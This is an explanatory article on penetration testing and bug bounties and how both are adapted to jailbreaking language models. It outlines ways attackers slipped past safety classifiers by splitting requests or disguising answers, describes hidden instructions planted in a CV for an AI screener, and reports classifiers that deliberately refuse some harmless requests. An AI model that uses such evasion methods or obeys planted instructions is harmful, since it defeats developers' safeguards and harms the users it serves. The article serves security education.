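# Penetration testing, bug bounties and their adaptation to AI jailbreaking

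## What penetration tests, bug bounties and jailbreaks are

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope, to report its flaws. A bug bounty is an offer, standing or time-limited, to pay outsiders for valid reports of such flaws. Organisations have commissioned penetration tests since the 1970s and run bug bounties since the 1990s. More recently, the companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adapted both practices to jailbreaks, which are inputs or techniques that get a model to produce what its developer has tried to block. In both fields, somebody attacks the system with permission so that its owner learns of a weakness before a criminal uses it. However, jailbreaks differ from ordinary software flaws in ways that limit what testers can prove.

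### An ordinary software flaw

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that an attacker could exploit. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system, and a patch as an action or tool that removes or reduces the vulnerability.

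The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 illustrates all of these terms. It was in OpenSSL, a free software library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. Two computers on an encrypted connection can exchange "heartbeats" to confirm that the connection is still active. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL's code did not check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, state a much larger length, and receive those bytes followed by whatever was next to them in the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that an attacker could repeat the request as often as necessary, and that the leaked memory might include login credentials and secret keys.

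The repair was small. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* places the missing check at line 1462 of one source file and line 2591 of another. One byte for the message type, two for the length field, the stated payload and sixteen bytes of padding must together be no longer than the record received:

1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ record length

OpenSSL (2014) published the corrected version, 1.0.1g, on 7 April 2014. Users who could not upgrade immediately could rebuild the library with heartbeats disabled. Anyone could test whether a server was safe by sending it a heartbeat with a false length and checking the response.

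### Four arrangements for finding flaws

In a penetration test, a system's owner hires a team to test its security. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, the assessors work under specific constraints, often launch real attacks on real systems, and usually look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any one of them would. Written rules of engagement state who may attack what, when and how. The team begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about the target before attacking it. The owner pays the team for its time, whether or not it finds anything.

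In a red team exercise, a team plays an adversary pursuing a set goal. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes an attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A penetration test of a bank's payment server would produce a list of the server's flaws, while a red team at the same bank might try to move money out unnoticed, through the server, a careless supplier or a deceived employee.

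In AI, "red teaming" is used more loosely to mean almost any search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Much of this search is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an attack model writes inputs, a target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the attack worked. The review also reports the criticism that AI red teaming is fragmented and lacks standard methods, whereas the older practice in cybersecurity has multi-stage engagements and structured reporting.

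A bug bounty pays for each finding and opens the search to people the owner has never met. *Improving Vulnerability Identification, Management, and Remediation* (Vought, 2020), a White House budget office memorandum to US federal agencies, describes standard penetration testing as private, contractual and specific in scope. A public bounty typically covers an organisation's key systems and rewards reports of any security risk that requires a fix with recognition, cash or something else. A private bounty has a narrower scope than a public one. Whoever runs a bounty must also triage incoming reports by checking them, removing duplicates and ranking the rest.

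Outside researchers need some assurance before they report flaws. Organisations can give it through safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the organisation a set time to fix it, and then publishes.

A contest is a timed event in which many people attack set targets for prizes or rank. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models.

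Penetration tests, contests and bug bounties differ most when nobody finds anything. A penetration test still records who tested which target and for how many days. A contest records the number of attempts. If a bounty receives no valid reports, the system may be secure, or nobody capable may have thought the reward worth the time.

### The safeguards on a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, some of it about weapons, poisons and computer attacks. Developers use safeguards to stop people from misusing what the model has learned. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. They come in layers, and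 a jailbreak may have to get past several.

The innermost layer is refusal training. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples of unacceptable requests and suitable responses. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as adding security to a system's architecture at a late stage, and compares it to the internet, which grew without security in mind. There are far more possible inputs than the examples can cover. A jailbreak aimed at this layer puts a request in a form different enough from the examples that the model answers it.

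Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model and usually smaller, that detect and block harmful requests or answers. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier version of these classifiers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Some split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, so the input classifier did not detect it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which checked answers without the questions.

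Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. The old system had 13 serious failures in about 695,000 test queries, and the new one had 2 in about 226,000, roughly half the rate. Two failures are few to base a rate on, but one would expect a decrease from closing a known gap.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's strongest models, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, but users experience it as needless refusals. The remaining safeguards are access rules, which limit who may use a model, and monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Monitoring cannot undo an answer the model has already given,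 but it can help the developer find a jailbreak that the other layers missed.

### Universal jailbreaks, narrow jailbreaks and prompt injection

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak works on only a few. Anthropic also defines a less serious category, the minor jailbreak, which gets a request through the safety margin without reaching anything the company seriously wants to block. Breadth matters because causing serious harm often takes several steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need a new one for each step.

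A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak means little without the threshold for "universal", because researchers set it differently. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of models by the non-profit FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain of misuse. When Cunningham and colleagues reported that no attack had defeated their final system, they applied a stricter test, in which an attack had to produce answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

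Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction. The attacker may have no access to the system, and the user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker and is trying to defeat the developer's safeguards.

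David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with "parameterised" queries, which keep commands and data apart whatever the user types. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should limit what a deceived model can do. Williams-King and colleagues trace prompt injection and some jailbreaks to this missing separation, so the two partly share a cause even though their attackers and victims differ.

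### Why a jailbreak is harder to pin down than a bug

Heartbleed was caused by a missing comparison at known places in the code. An AI model has no equivalent place to look, because its behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical values adjusted during training. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that data shapes these models, rather than a programmer's logic as in ordinary software. Their flaws are therefore often harder to pinpoint, though they can still be easy to exploit.

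Repair is also uncertain. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which drew on a workshop of security and AI specialists, warned that fixing a model may require expensive retraining, make it worse at legitimate work, or not be feasible. Developers can often add or retrain a classifier instead. When Anthropic did this for a reported bypass of Fable 5, the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. Much depends on what counts as a fix. A developer can usually block the reported technique, but showing that a variation on it will fail is much harder. By contrast, the check added to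 OpenSSL rejects every overlong heartbeat.

There is also the matter of chance. Models normally choose among likely next tokens with some randomness, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this by putting the same prompts to four small open models under different random seeds and different settings of "temperature", which controls the amount of randomness. Across 70,080 responses, between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, produced both refusals and compliance. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. But the difficulty for testers is general. If a technique works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

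1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* = 1% and tries are independent, at least one of a hundred tries will succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some requests fail however often they are repeated, but repetition clearly helps. CAISI advises testers to repeat attacks for this reason. In its experiments on hijacking AI agents, repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Some software bugs are also intermittent, particularly those that depend on timing, but with these a programmer can hope to find and remove the cause.

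A jailbreak that stops a model from refusing still needs grading, because the model's answer may be useless. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguising techniques on difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. In their red-teaming, they therefore counted an answer as harmful only if it earned at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer.

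The severity of a jailbreak also depends on uplift, which is how much more the model's answer helps an attacker than the tools already available. Anthropic's draft scheme for scoring severity illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else could would have helped an attacker a great deal, but the same output today provides no uplift because every scanner already detects the flaw. By contrast, a server that leaks its secret keys has a serious flaw regardless of what other tools the attacker has.

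| Security concept | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Gap in a model's safeguards | No faulty line to locate; people disagree about what counts |
| Exploit | Jailbreak | May work on one run and fail on the next |
| Patch | Retraining or a new classifier | Lowers a success rate; may block harmless requests |
| Penetration test | Commissioned attack on a model's safeguards | Success depends on a grading threshold |
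| Red team exercise | AI red teaming | Often a search for bad outputs, with no wider simulated attack |
| Bug bounty | Payment for reported jailbreaks | The developer must define breadth and harm before it can judge a claim |
| SQL injection | Indirect prompt injection | No dependable separation of commands from data |
| Severity of a flaw | Uplift from a jailbreak | Falls as other available tools improve |

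## The Multics break-in study and the first penetration teams

People argued about what a break-in test can prove long before anyone ran such tests on language models. In the early 1970s two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, broke into the Multics operating system and described how they did it in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). Publishing such details was unusual, and they complained that managers whose systems had failed these tests rarely allowed it. They also argued that a team of attackers can show that a system has flaws but not that it has none.

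### Shared computers and the first government panels

Until the 1960s a computer normally ran its users' programs one after another. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, and by 1963 MIT's system could serve 24. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the concern for computer security to this change. Different users' programs and data sat in the same main memory, and the operators could not see who was at the terminals. Universities did not worry much about one user reading another's files, but a military computer might hold top-secret files and serve people not cleared to see them.

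The problem became public in April 1967, at a computer conference in Atlantic City. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, described weaknesses in personnel, hardware, software and communications in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967). Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency said in the same session that a secure system must treat its users' programs as hostile. By then RAND staff had already tried to bypass the controls of some early time-sharing systems for the government. A defence contractor also proposed selling time on a computer it used for a classified aircraft project to commercial users, and the Department of Defense realised that it had no policy on such sharing.

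That October the department set up a task force under Ware, which reported in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970). It proposed that the computer keep a security label for every user, terminal and file. Someone with a secret clearance could then read only files labeled secret or lower. The task force also warned that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test exhaustively.

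Schell thought Ware's panel had listed problems but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned a second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, which finished its report in October. Anderson's panel concluded that no existing system could safely hold information that some of its users were not cleared to see. The Air Force therefore had to dedicate each machine to one level of classification at a time, at an estimated extra cost of $100 million a year.

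Part of the panel's evidence came from "tiger teams", specialists who had permission to try to get around a system's security controls. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the panel reported that these teams had succeeded every time. It judged that patching the holes they used would be difficult, expensive and probably futile. Instead it proposed an $8 million research programme built around a "security kernel", a core of the operating system that would check every attempt by a program to access data. The kernel had to be small enough to prove correct.

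### The attack on Multics

Multics was a good test of the panel's pessimism because its designers had made security a primary goal from the start. The Air Force Data Services Center wanted a single machine to serve Pentagon users at every level from unclassified to top secret, and Honeywell's Multics was a candidate. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen its security. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough already, and that the Air Force ordered the break-in study to show otherwise. The testers therefore had a result in mind, and Schell himself had formulated the idea of the security kernel that they would recommend, but anyone with access to the system could check whether the attacks worked.

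The study ran from March 1972 to June 1973. The testers' main target was the Multics installation at MIT, where the Air Force bought computer time. They used accounts with no special privileges, but any user there could read the system's source code. They also had a duplicate system at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, where they could debug an attack before using it at MIT. Both men had worked on Multics at MIT, but they had left months before anyone considered the study.

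Their ground rules were to behave as a spy would, reading or changing sensitive data without detection, but to do no real harm. They kept their attack programs encrypted when not in use and locked the listings in a safe approved for top-secret papers. The work took less effort than one person working half-time. They aimed to find only one flaw each in hardware, software and procedures.

Multics divided memory into segments, and the hardware was supposed to check a user's permissions whenever a program read or wrote one. Karger and Schell wrote a program called the subverter, which tested the security hardware once a minute for 1,100 hours. No component failed, but the tests exposed a design error that made the processor skip the permission check if a program placed certain instructions in an exact layout. Honeywell told them informally that a modification at MIT had introduced the error,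 and that the company had then made the same modification at every other site.

Karger and Schell found three flaws in the software. Multics sorted programs into eight "rings" of privilege, with the core of the operating system in ring 0. When a user's program called ring 0 to write to an address, a routine first checked that the user had permission to write there. One flaw involved a form of address that changed after its first use, so the check passed for one location and ring 0 then wrote to another.

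The other two software flaws came from changes the designers made for convenience. To save time, they had moved a privileged error-handling routine into the ring where users' programs ran, and a hostile user could misdirect it. They had also unlocked a register, a small store inside the processor, although much of the code in ring 0 assumed that users could not change it. Programmers began an audit to find all the code that relied on the lock but never finished it.

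The testers could use these flaws to defeat the procedures meant to catch intruders. They changed the identity that Multics used to decide what they could read, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They reached the password file, altered system files, and reset the dates of last modification, which administrators checked for signs of tampering. Mistakes in retyping attack code from Rome crashed MIT's machine twice. After another failed attempt, maintenance staff blamed the crash on a disk error.

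| Area | Task | Hours of work | Computer charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Bypass the permission check | 73 | $280 |
| Software | Use an address that changes after checking | 30 | $330 |
| Software | Misdirect the error-handling routine (confirmed only) | 2.5 | $20 |
| Software | Exploit the unlocked register | 88.5 | $550 |
| Procedures | Forge a user's identity | 15 | $120 |
| Procedures | Plant a trapdoor | 18 | $80 |
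| Procedures | Reach the password file | 30 | $180 |
| | Total | 257 | $1,560 |

These estimates are the testers' own and exclude the work of writing the subverter. Identifying each software flaw took an hour or less. The testers spent more than half of the total turning flaws into convenient tools. Karger and Schell thought that a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics programming experience could have done the same.

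### The trapdoor

A trapdoor is hidden code that lets in whoever knows how to trigger it, so an attacker can keep access even after somebody repairs the flaw they first used. Karger and Schell added one to the compiled code of an obscure routine in MIT's Multics library. The routine worked normally unless the calling program supplied a particular 72-bit key, which made it copy any word of memory that ring 0 could reach. After learning of the results in spring 1973, Honeywell recompiled the routine so that the trapdoor would not spread to other sites.

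They planted another trapdoor in the software for the 6180, Honeywell's next Multics machine, and this one did spread. Karger and Schell confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Air Force's computer in the Pentagon. Their 1974 report only hinted at it, and nobody found it until about a year later, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. In the same retrospective, they write that they left no trapdoors behind. Presumably they did not count this one because it needed one instruction changed before it could do harm.

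Ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding such a trapdoor. A 72-bit key has 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible values. At ten million tests a second, the rate used in a similar example in Irvine's *Security*, trying every key would take about 15 million years. Inspecting the code is more promising but still unreliable. Irvine also reports that a tiger team in the 1960s told a system's developers it had planted something, and the developers could not find it.

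Recompiling the system from its source code removes a trapdoor that exists only in the compiled version. However, Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could alter the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, to reinsert the trapdoor each time. Ken Thompson later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

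Karger and Schell recommended that the Air Force use Multics only where every user held at least a secret clearance, and only after security improvements. The most important improvement was to label every segment, directory and process with its classification. Opening the machine to uncleared users would require rebuilding the operating system around a security kernel. Honeywell made the security improvements part of the standard product, but the Air Force stopped the kernel project in 1976.

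### The flaw hypothesis method

Most testing at this time meant reading code by hand to find mistakes. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) called the available techniques "quite primitive". System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off, had a more orderly procedure called the flaw hypothesis method, which Clark Weissman described in 1973 and Richard Linde in 1975. A graduate class at the University of Michigan later used it on the Michigan Terminal System, a shared operating system with about 25,000 user accounts, at the invitation of the university's computing centre. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, includes a flaw that illustrates each step of the method.

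The testers begin by studying the system. At Michigan, the computing centre's staff lectured on its internal structure and handed over the documentation and code. The students learned that one segment of memory recorded each user's privileges, and that users' programs were not supposed to touch it. They also learned how a program asked the system to read a line of text. The program supplied a list of addresses where the system should put the results, such as address A for the line's number and address B for its length. The system checked that every address was in the user's own memory and then carried out the request.

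Next, the testers write down ways the system might fail. Weissman's *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995) lists ten productive sources of ideas, starting with past flaws in similar systems and including unclear designs and badly specified interfaces. The Michigan students noticed that the list of addresses was in the user's memory, so address A could point to the place in the list that held address B. The system would then overwrite B after checking it.

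The testers then check their hypotheses, by reasoning and reading code where possible and by live tests where necessary. In Weissman's experience, four people working for six months on a weakly protected system would write about 1,000 hypotheses, assess 400 and confirm 50 to 100. At Michigan, the students confirmed the flaw with a simple program. To show that it mattered, they prepared a line whose number was an address in the protected segment and whose length was the value they wanted to put there. The system approved both addresses, wrote the line number over B, and then wrote the length to the forbidden location.

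Testers should use each confirmed flaw to look for others like it. The students found this one in several routines and traced it to a general problem, the gap between when the system checked an address and when it used it. The changing-address attack on Multics exploited the same gap. The students also worked out that someone who could write to the protected segment could gain the privileges needed to switch off the hardware's protection of the operating system, and so control the whole machine. They then concentrated on finding other ways to write to that segment.

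Weissman's version ends with repair, in which the testers recommend fixes or outside precautions. *Lecture 20* (2025), from a UC Davis security course, notes that testers usually leave this step to the system's designers, who are better at it. The lecture also criticises three of the four later test standards it covers for putting too little emphasis on generalising from confirmed flaws. The known flaws were gone from the system by the time the Michigan students published.

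### Patching and certification

Generalising was meant to answer the complaint that testing leads only to "penetrate and patch", an endless cycle of break-ins and repairs. The history of Multics supported that complaint. In February 1973, MIT's programmers independently fixed the changing-address flaw by rejecting every address of the type that the attack used. Karger and Schell observed that this solved the specific problem but not the general one, which is also true of many repairs for jailbreaks.

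Honeywell's new 6180 hardware made the old software attacks impossible, but Karger and Schell soon found new ones. One took less than five hours to go from idea to working attack. They demonstrated it in September 1973 by sending an illicit message to the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, and Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March. By 1974, the list of known, unrepaired holes in MIT's installation had reached its sixth revision (Saltzer, 1974, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*).

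Weissman accepted that "hack and patch" was a losing strategy, because the vendor must fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. But he replied that his method was a systematic review of the whole system, and that most products improve through successive repairs. His defense seems fair where testers trace a flaw to its general cause, but they still cannot know how many other causes remain. Hebbard and colleagues concluded that the Michigan system offered "excellent security" because an intensive search had found only a few critical flaws. But they also reported finding flaws at an increasing rate until they ran out of time, which suggests that a longer search would have found more.

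The US government eventually made penetration testing mandatory for its most trusted systems. The Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book, rated systems from C1 to A1. Evaluators had to penetration-test systems in the three highest classes, B2, B3 and A1, and vendors had to fix every known flaw. Systems in the lower classes, which needed no such test, were for protected settings, and Weissman thought an attack on them would nearly always succeed.

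Under these rules, a penetration test was one piece of evidence among several. Evaluators also examined the security policy, the design and the code, and class A1 required mathematical proofs about the design. Weissman agreed with Karger and Schell that testing could not show that a system had no flaws, and claimed only that testing could put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. Multics, with its security improvements, received a B2 rating in 1985.

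Karger and Schell were still critical of penetration testing in 2002, although one of them then worked at an IBM laboratory that carried out authorised break-ins. They agreed that such tests find some kinds of flaws that can be repaired, but called the tests "utterly useless" for finding malicious code that responds only to a secret key. They considered such code the most attractive weapon for a professional attacker.

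## How a professional network penetration test runs, from reconnaissance to report

Karger and Schell attacked one large computer whose design they already knew. By the early 1990s an organisation was more likely to have many smaller machines on a network, some reachable from the internet, and perhaps no complete list of them. Testers therefore had to start by finding out what there was to attack. Two published guides now describe how professionals run a test, and much of their advice is about preparation and record-keeping rather than the break-in.

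### From SATAN to written standards

In *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* (1993), Dan Farmer of Sun Microsystems and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology proposed that system administrators look at their own machines as an intruder would. They posted the paper to an internet discussion group for Unix security. They listed NASA, MIT and Sun among the places they had seen intruders break into. Most break-ins were thought to rely on weak passwords, but less was known about more advanced methods because they were harder to detect.

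The two men were also writing a program, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. It probed a network, listed the security flaws it found and explained how to fix them. Farmer planned to release it free on the internet, and his employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column, Farmer argued that SATAN would force managers to fix flaws they already knew about, while many security experts feared it would become a powerful tool for hackers. The chief of the US Defense Department's computer-security team compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old.

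Farmer and Venema released SATAN anyway, on 5 April 1995 according to This Day in Tech History's *Could it be … SATAN?*. A month later, the Los Angeles Times' *Technology* (1995) column reported that Sun had rehired Farmer, who agreed not to work on SATAN on company time. The Independent pointed out that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public, but that few people knew where to find the information. The program therefore helped unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and it also helped busy administrators by sparing them the search. Farmer's view has largely prevailed, since defenders now routinely use scanners of this kind, but that does not establish how much damage the release did in 1995.

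Thirteen years later, NIST published a guide for US federal agencies that treats scanning as ordinary work. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which practitioners usually call SP 800-115, describes penetration testing as one technique among many, alongside reviewing documents and checking settings. A group of working testers developed *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), which was already under public discussion in 2011. Its founders wanted businesses to know what they should get when they buy a test.

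| PTES stage | Nearest phase in SP 800-115 |
|---|---|
| Pre-engagement interactions | Planning |
| Intelligence gathering | Discovery, first part |
| Threat modelling | None of its own; planners identify assets and threats |
| Vulnerability analysis | Discovery, second part |
| Exploitation | Attack |
| Post-exploitation | Attack, with a loop back to discovery |
| Reporting | Reporting, alongside all the other phases |

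### Permission and rules of engagement

Suppose Penmoor, a fictional wholesaler of veterinary medicines, hires four testers for three weeks. Vets order through its website, and its directors worry that somebody will steal customer records or divert controlled drugs. Penmoor has a head office and two warehouses, and it recently bought a smaller rival.

The testers and Penmoor's directors first agree on what the testers may attack. PTES treats this "scope" separately from the rules of engagement, which cover how the testing happens, while SP 800-115 puts both in one document. The directors would like the testers to find the company's network unaided, because a real attacker would have to. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* says this would be more realistic but warns of the legal risk, since a tester who guesses wrongly might break into a hospital's network instead. Penmoor therefore supplies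 two ranges of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, and the testers check that the company owns them. An outside firm hosts the ordering website, so the testers need that firm's permission too. The system that controls the vaccine refrigerators goes on a list of systems they must not touch.

The rules of engagement list the testers' names, their working hours, the permitted methods and the addresses their attacks will come from, so that Penmoor can tell these attacks from real ones. If the testers find signs of a real intruder, they must stop work on the affected machines and call a named manager. They need written approval for any false story they use to deceive staff. They may prove that they reached the customer records, for example by capturing the database's table names, but may not read the records themselves.

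The directors also decide who will know about the test. In an overt test, the IT staff know and can help limit any disruption. A covert test, which only senior managers know about, shows whether the staff notice an attack, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that it costs more and misses many flaws. Penmoor compromises by telling nobody in the IT department except the IT manager.

The testers don't start until Penmoor has signed a permission document. In it, Penmoor acknowledges that testing can crash systems and releases the testers from liability if that happens. Without such permission, the same work is a crime in many countries. Salesforce's training material gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies even if the tester means no harm.

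### Reconnaissance

Passive reconnaissance uses information that other people already hold, so the target receives no traffic from the testers. In active reconnaissance, testers send traffic to the target's machines and study the replies. PTES's *Intelligence Gathering* adds a "semi-passive" level, in which testers do only what an ordinary visitor to the company's website might do. SP 800-115 also recommends searching public records, but it uses "passive discovery" to mean listening to traffic on a network without sending any.

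Penmoor's testers begin with the public registers of internet addresses, where they find a third range, which belonged to the rival company that Penmoor bought. It is outside the agreed scope, so the testers ask before going further, and Penmoor adds it. They plan to look at this range early. PTES notes that remote offices often have poor security even where the central ones are well protected, and a newly bought company may have the same problem.

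Penmoor advertises for a network administrator with experience of one manufacturer's firewall, the device that filters traffic between Penmoor and the internet. The testers can study that product before they send it any traffic. Tender documents and administrators' questions on public forums may reveal similar details.

Penmoor's staff page names its managers, and its price lists are PDF files. PDFs often contain metadata such as the author's user name, the software used and where the file was stored. Each user name in Penmoor's price lists is an initial followed by a surname, so the testers can turn the staff page into a list of probable login names. They can also write a more convincing email to the finance department, if the rules allow it.

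They then search for leaked credentials. Criminals who break into websites often publish or sell the passwords they find, and many people use one password for several accounts. In an old leak from a shopping site, the testers find a warehouse manager's work email address and a password. Penmoor's home page links to a login page for remote staff, so the testers may be able to get in without exploiting a software flaw. Trying the password would be an attack, so they save it for later. They also need to know how many failed attempts will lock an account, to avoid locking out Penmoor's employees. PTES suggests finding this out on a single unimportant account.

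Some of this information may be wrong. The advertisement might describe a firewall that Penmoor has since replaced, and the manager may have changed the password years ago. Active probing can settle some of these questions.

The testers use a scanner to send messages to every address in the three ranges and record which ones reply. A machine that replies may be running several services, such as email or a website, each reached through a numbered "port". The replies often reveal what software is running and which version. At Penmoor, 14 machines reply, and 13 of them are in the IT department's inventory. The other is an old file-transfer server in the rival's range. The testers move it to the top of their list because a machine nobody knows about probably isn't getting security updates.

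Scans miss machines that are switched off or hidden by firewalls, and administrators can make a service report a false version. Scarfone and colleagues warn that some scans can crash older systems, so the testers probe the old server cautiously and outside business hours. They record the time of each scan, because PTES recommends measuring whether the client's staff detect it, but Penmoor's staff detect none of them.

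This work takes up much of a test because mistakes do less damage at this stage than later. An attack designed for the wrong version of a program wastes time and may crash it, and a clumsy login attempt may alert the staff. PTES's *Exploitation* says that, after proper preparation, the attack should be "a precision strike". Penmoor's testers have to piece together their information from fragments, unlike the students at Michigan, whose computing centre gave them its documents.

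How much research the testers do depends on what the client will pay for. PTES describes three levels of information gathering. The first relies almost entirely on automated tools. The second, which Penmoor has paid for, adds manual analysis and a good understanding of the business. The third is for tests that imitate a foreign state, and may include building relationships with employees on social networks. A testing firm might research every part of a company in a test lasting two or three months, but it would have little reason to study the chief executive's finances for a short test of one web application.

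### Threat modelling and the search for weaknesses

The testers now have more leads than they can follow in three weeks. The next stage of PTES, threat modelling, helps them choose. PTES's *Threat Modeling* requires them to identify the company's valuable assets, the business processes that depend on those assets, the groups that might attack and those groups' capabilities. It also covers what would motivate each group.

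Penmoor's customer database shares a server with its staff records, an arrangement that PTES gives as an example. A competitor might want the customer list, while the staff records contain bank details and would attract fraudsters. The testers would have missed the fraudsters if they had considered only the ordering system. They make the database server their main target and rank every lead by whether it might help them reach it.

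TaoSecurity's *Risk Modeling, not "Threat Modeling"* (2011), a blog post about the new standard, objected to the name of this stage because a model that includes a company's assets and business processes describes its risks, and threats are only one part of those. The blogger admitted that the issue was not life or death, but the objection identifies the stage's purpose, which is to connect a technical flaw to a loss that the directors would care about.

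The testers look for flaws by comparing the software they have identified with databases of known vulnerabilities. Automated scanners do this quickly but produce many false alarms. They also tend to assess each flaw separately, although several minor flaws can be serious in combination. People work more slowly but can spot new or obscure problems. At Penmoor, a scanner falsely reports a severe flaw in the ordering website. It also gives a low rating to a setting that lets anybody see the names of files on the old server. One file's name suggests that it contains settings for the staff database, so the testers take this flaw more seriously.

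### The attack and what follows entry

The testers try the warehouse manager's leaked password once, and it fails. They then turn to the old server, where the administrator's account still has the manufacturer's default password. Scarfone and colleagues list misconfigurations first among the flaws that testers commonly exploit, and note that insecure default settings are usually easy to exploit. Their list also includes missing length checks, like the one behind Heartbleed.

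Control of a forgotten server may not matter much on its own. PTES's *Post Exploitation* tells testers to judge a captured machine by how sensitive its data is and how useful it would be for getting further into the network. On Penmoor's server, the settings file contains a working password for the database. The testers now repeat their reconnaissance from inside the network, where the outer firewall no longer hides machines from them. SP 800-115 shows this as a loop from the attack phase back to discovery. The testers find the database server, log in, record each table's name and number of entries, and stop there.

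By this point the testers could do serious harm, and PTES has its strictest rules for this stage. They must list everything they do on a captured machine and encrypt any data they collect. They must not delete the client's logs without authorisation. Anything they install to keep their access must require a login or a similar check, so that a stranger cannot use it too. Afterwards they reverse their changes where possible and give Penmoor a list that marks any they could not reverse. Karger and Schell's trapdoor at the Pentagon is a good argument for such a list. A penetration-testing book from Manning explains that cleaning up means removing leftover files and backdoors, not hiding what the testers did.

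### The report and the retest

In SP 800-115, reporting runs alongside the other phases. The testers tell Penmoor about the default password on the day they use it, because a real attacker could find it just as easily. Their final report describes each flaw, rates the risk and recommends a repair. PTES calls for an executive report as well as a technical one, since the directors and the network administrators need different information.

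Scarfone and colleagues want testers to look for root causes, as in the flaw hypothesis method. A report that only told Penmoor to change a password would be a poor one, because it would leave two problems unsolved. Penmoor never made a full list of the machines it acquired with its rival, so there may be other forgotten ones, and its staff failed to notice several days of scanning.

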